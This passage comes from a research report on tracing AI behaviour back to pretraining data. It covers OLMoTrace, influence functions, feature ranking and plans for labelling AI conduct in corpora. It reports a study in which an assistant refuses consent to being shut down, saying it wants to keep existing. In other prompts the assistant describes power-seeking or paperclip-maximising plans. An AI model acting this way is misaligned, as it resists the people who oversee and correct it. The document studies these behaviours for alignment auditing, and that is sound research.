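4. It merges overlapping stretches, and merges excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how much distinctive vocabulary they share with the user's prompt and the model's answer.

OLMoTrace's first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. In one example, it matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" from a model's Tolkien-style story to fan fiction about hobbits. Ai2 has also connected the tool to Olmo 3, according to a tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean.

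The results are often only loosely related to the answer. GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, and the top-ranked document averaged 1.82. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer. A model may have learned a phrase from thousands of other pages, or learned the idea behind it from text that shares none of its words.

Small changes in wording can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables in code snippets and searched for the originals. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked, because every new name interrupted a match. Similar problems could arise if a model retold a story about HAL 9000 but renamed the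 computer.

### Influence functions and the shutdown prompt

Influence functions can find relevant training text that shares no words with a model's answer. They estimate how the answer's probability would change if one more copy of a text were in the training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work had 300 million. The estimate for a training text *z* is

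influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and f for the log-probability of the answer. The gradient ∇f is the direction of parameter change that would raise f fastest. The gradient ∇L is the direction that would most increase the model's prediction error on *z*, so training on *z* pushes the parameters the opposite way. The matrix H describes how sharply the overall training error curves in each direction, which determines how far the parameters would move. H is much too large to compute for a big model, so Grosse and colleagues' main advance was a fast approximation.

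In the experiment most relevant to alignment, a user told an AI assistant that it had to be shut down and asked for its consent. The assistant refused, saying it would prefer to continue existing and learning. Grosse and colleagues then looked for the training passages that had most increased the probability of this answer.

For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages only shared phrases with the answer. One was about bishops in colonial America and another about a coalition government in Israel. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a novel in which the spaceship computer Hal says it enjoys working with the crew and asks why they must leave. Most of the others were science fiction about lifelike AIs, many of which wanted to survive. But one passage from a separate keyword search was about chronic illness, with the parts of a suffering body arguing among themselves.

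For two other prompts, the top passages for the largest model were almost entirely nonfiction articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The assistant described an unstoppable plan for making paperclips in one case, and a goal of gaining power and resources in the other. If these estimates are right, science fiction and serious writing about AI risk may encourage different kinds of bad behaviour, which is a good reason for auditors to record format and conduct together.

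Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was probably imitating descriptions of AI at an abstract level rather than copying sentences. They consider their results strong support for imitation but only weak evidence against sophisticated planning, because the influence of text about planning could be spread over too many passages for any one to stand out. The models they analysed were smaller than the assistant and had only been pretrained, while the assistant had also been post-trained. They searched at least ten million passages per prompt, but this was only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some more influential passages. No single passage had much effect, and even an influence of 0.1, which would raise the answer's probability by about 11 percent, was rare.

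The method also seems to miss some relationships. A passage had a clear influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. "The first President of the United States was George Washington" influenced a question about the first president, but reversing the sentence removed nearly all of its influence. Similarly, a news report that begins with an AI's refusal and only then mentions the shutdown order might appear to have no influence on the shutdown prompt. Grosse and colleagues note that this may be a flaw in the estimates and that models could still learn from reversed text.

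### Checking influence estimates

Retraining a model without the supposedly influential text is the most direct check on an influence estimate. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used the same approximation to study reasoning, and justified it partly with retraining experiments. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a less encouraging case, in which Coalson and colleagues used influence estimates to find the documents that made a small model toxic. Removing the top 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by 33 percent but noticeably damaged the model's general ability.

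The document scores had mixed several things, including common words, odd tokens in harmless pages and toxic passages. When the researchers instead suppressed the influence of about 2 percent of tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. Auditors of AI conduct should therefore record where in a document the conduct occurs, so that developers can try changing that passage instead of deleting the whole page.

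Matlin and colleagues also stress that a text's past influence doesn't show what adding more of it would do, since a model may already have learned what it can from such text. They argue that researchers should use influence estimates to suggest general properties of useful or harmful text, then test them on new data against methods that need less compute. For example, the result for the shutdown prompt suggests a label for characters who plead to survive, whether or not they are AIs, but only a training experiment could show whether the label is useful.

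*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of attribution methods may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick whichever method supports the conclusion they prefer.

Vetter and colleagues instead ranked web pages by how strongly each page activated a model's misalignment features. To check the ranking, they fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 pages for each of 23 features, and the intended feature became more active in 21 cases. Most of the top pages were opinionated blog posts or descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites. An auditor could add fan sites to the list of candidates, since their pages describe in a few paragraphs what a character does and may never use the term "AI". But the ranking doesn't show that the models learned those features from such pages.

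| Tool | What it starts from | What it returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | a word or phrase | counts and matching documents | misses paraphrases |
| OLMoTrace | a model's answer | documents that share phrases with the answer | a shared phrase may not be the cause |
| Influence functions | a prompt and an answer | passages with the largest estimated effect | costly, and only approximate retraining |
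| Feature ranking | a feature inside a model | pages that activate the feature | shows a link, not a cause |

Tice and colleagues hope that such methods will identify the pretraining data that most affects a finished model's alignment. For now, the methods are more useful for suggesting what to label than for replacing labels, because each search starts from one behaviour in one model. Conduct labels describe the corpus, so developers can reuse them for any model they train on it.

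### What still has to be built

The first missing piece is an annotation guide, a set of written rules that lets different people label the same document in the same way. It would have to settle cases such as these:

- An AI lies to a burglar because its owner told it to.
- An AI bluffs in a game of poker.
- An AI deceives its operators in a dream or a training exercise.
- A character claims that an AI lied, and the text never settles whether it did.

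Johnson and colleagues spent several months refining their rules for narrative. Rules for AI conduct could take longer, since labellers may also disagree about which acts are wrong. The guide should ask them to record the act first and judge it separately.

The second piece is a set of hand-labelled test documents. Estimating a recall of about 90 percent to within five percentage points takes around 140 documents that belong to the category. If only one document in 1,000 belonged, an auditor would have to read about 140,000 random documents to find that many. It would be more practical to combine documents from several searches, such as searches for keyword matches, creative writing without any of the keywords, and pages that activate misalignment features.

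The overlap between the searches also gives a rough estimate of how many documents they all missed. Suppose a keyword search finds 80 stories about deceptive AIs, feature ranking finds 50, and 40 are in both sets. Feature ranking has then found half of the keyword stories. If it finds half of all such stories, there are about 100 in total. The two searches together found 90, so they missed about ten. The number missed is probably higher, because a story that is easy to find one way is often easy to find the other way.

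Auditors also need labels that cover more than a passage. They could split a novel into chapters and have a large model list each AI's acts, with the supporting sentences and their positions. A second prompt could then combine the lists into one record per character, noting whether a lie is exposed or a decision reversed in a later chapter. This would cost much more than labelling short pages, and errors in early chapters could carry over into the final record. Researchers would need to test the method on complete novels that people had read and labelled.

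The last gap is in languages and dates. Dolma and its successor are almost entirely in English. Johnson and colleagues made a first comparison with Arabic, German and French text and found similar patterns of narrative, but they say that other languages need more work. Keyword lists also don't translate neatly. The usual abbreviation for AI is "KI" in German and "IA" in French, and a character search for "IA" would also match "CIA".

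A labeller trained mostly on older stories about robots could do badly on recent text, because the web now contains many more chatbot transcripts and reports about AI agents than it did at the time of C4's crawl. Auditors could use the crawl dates in Dolma 3 to test the labeller separately on each year's pages, but they would need another source for anything newer than the corpus.
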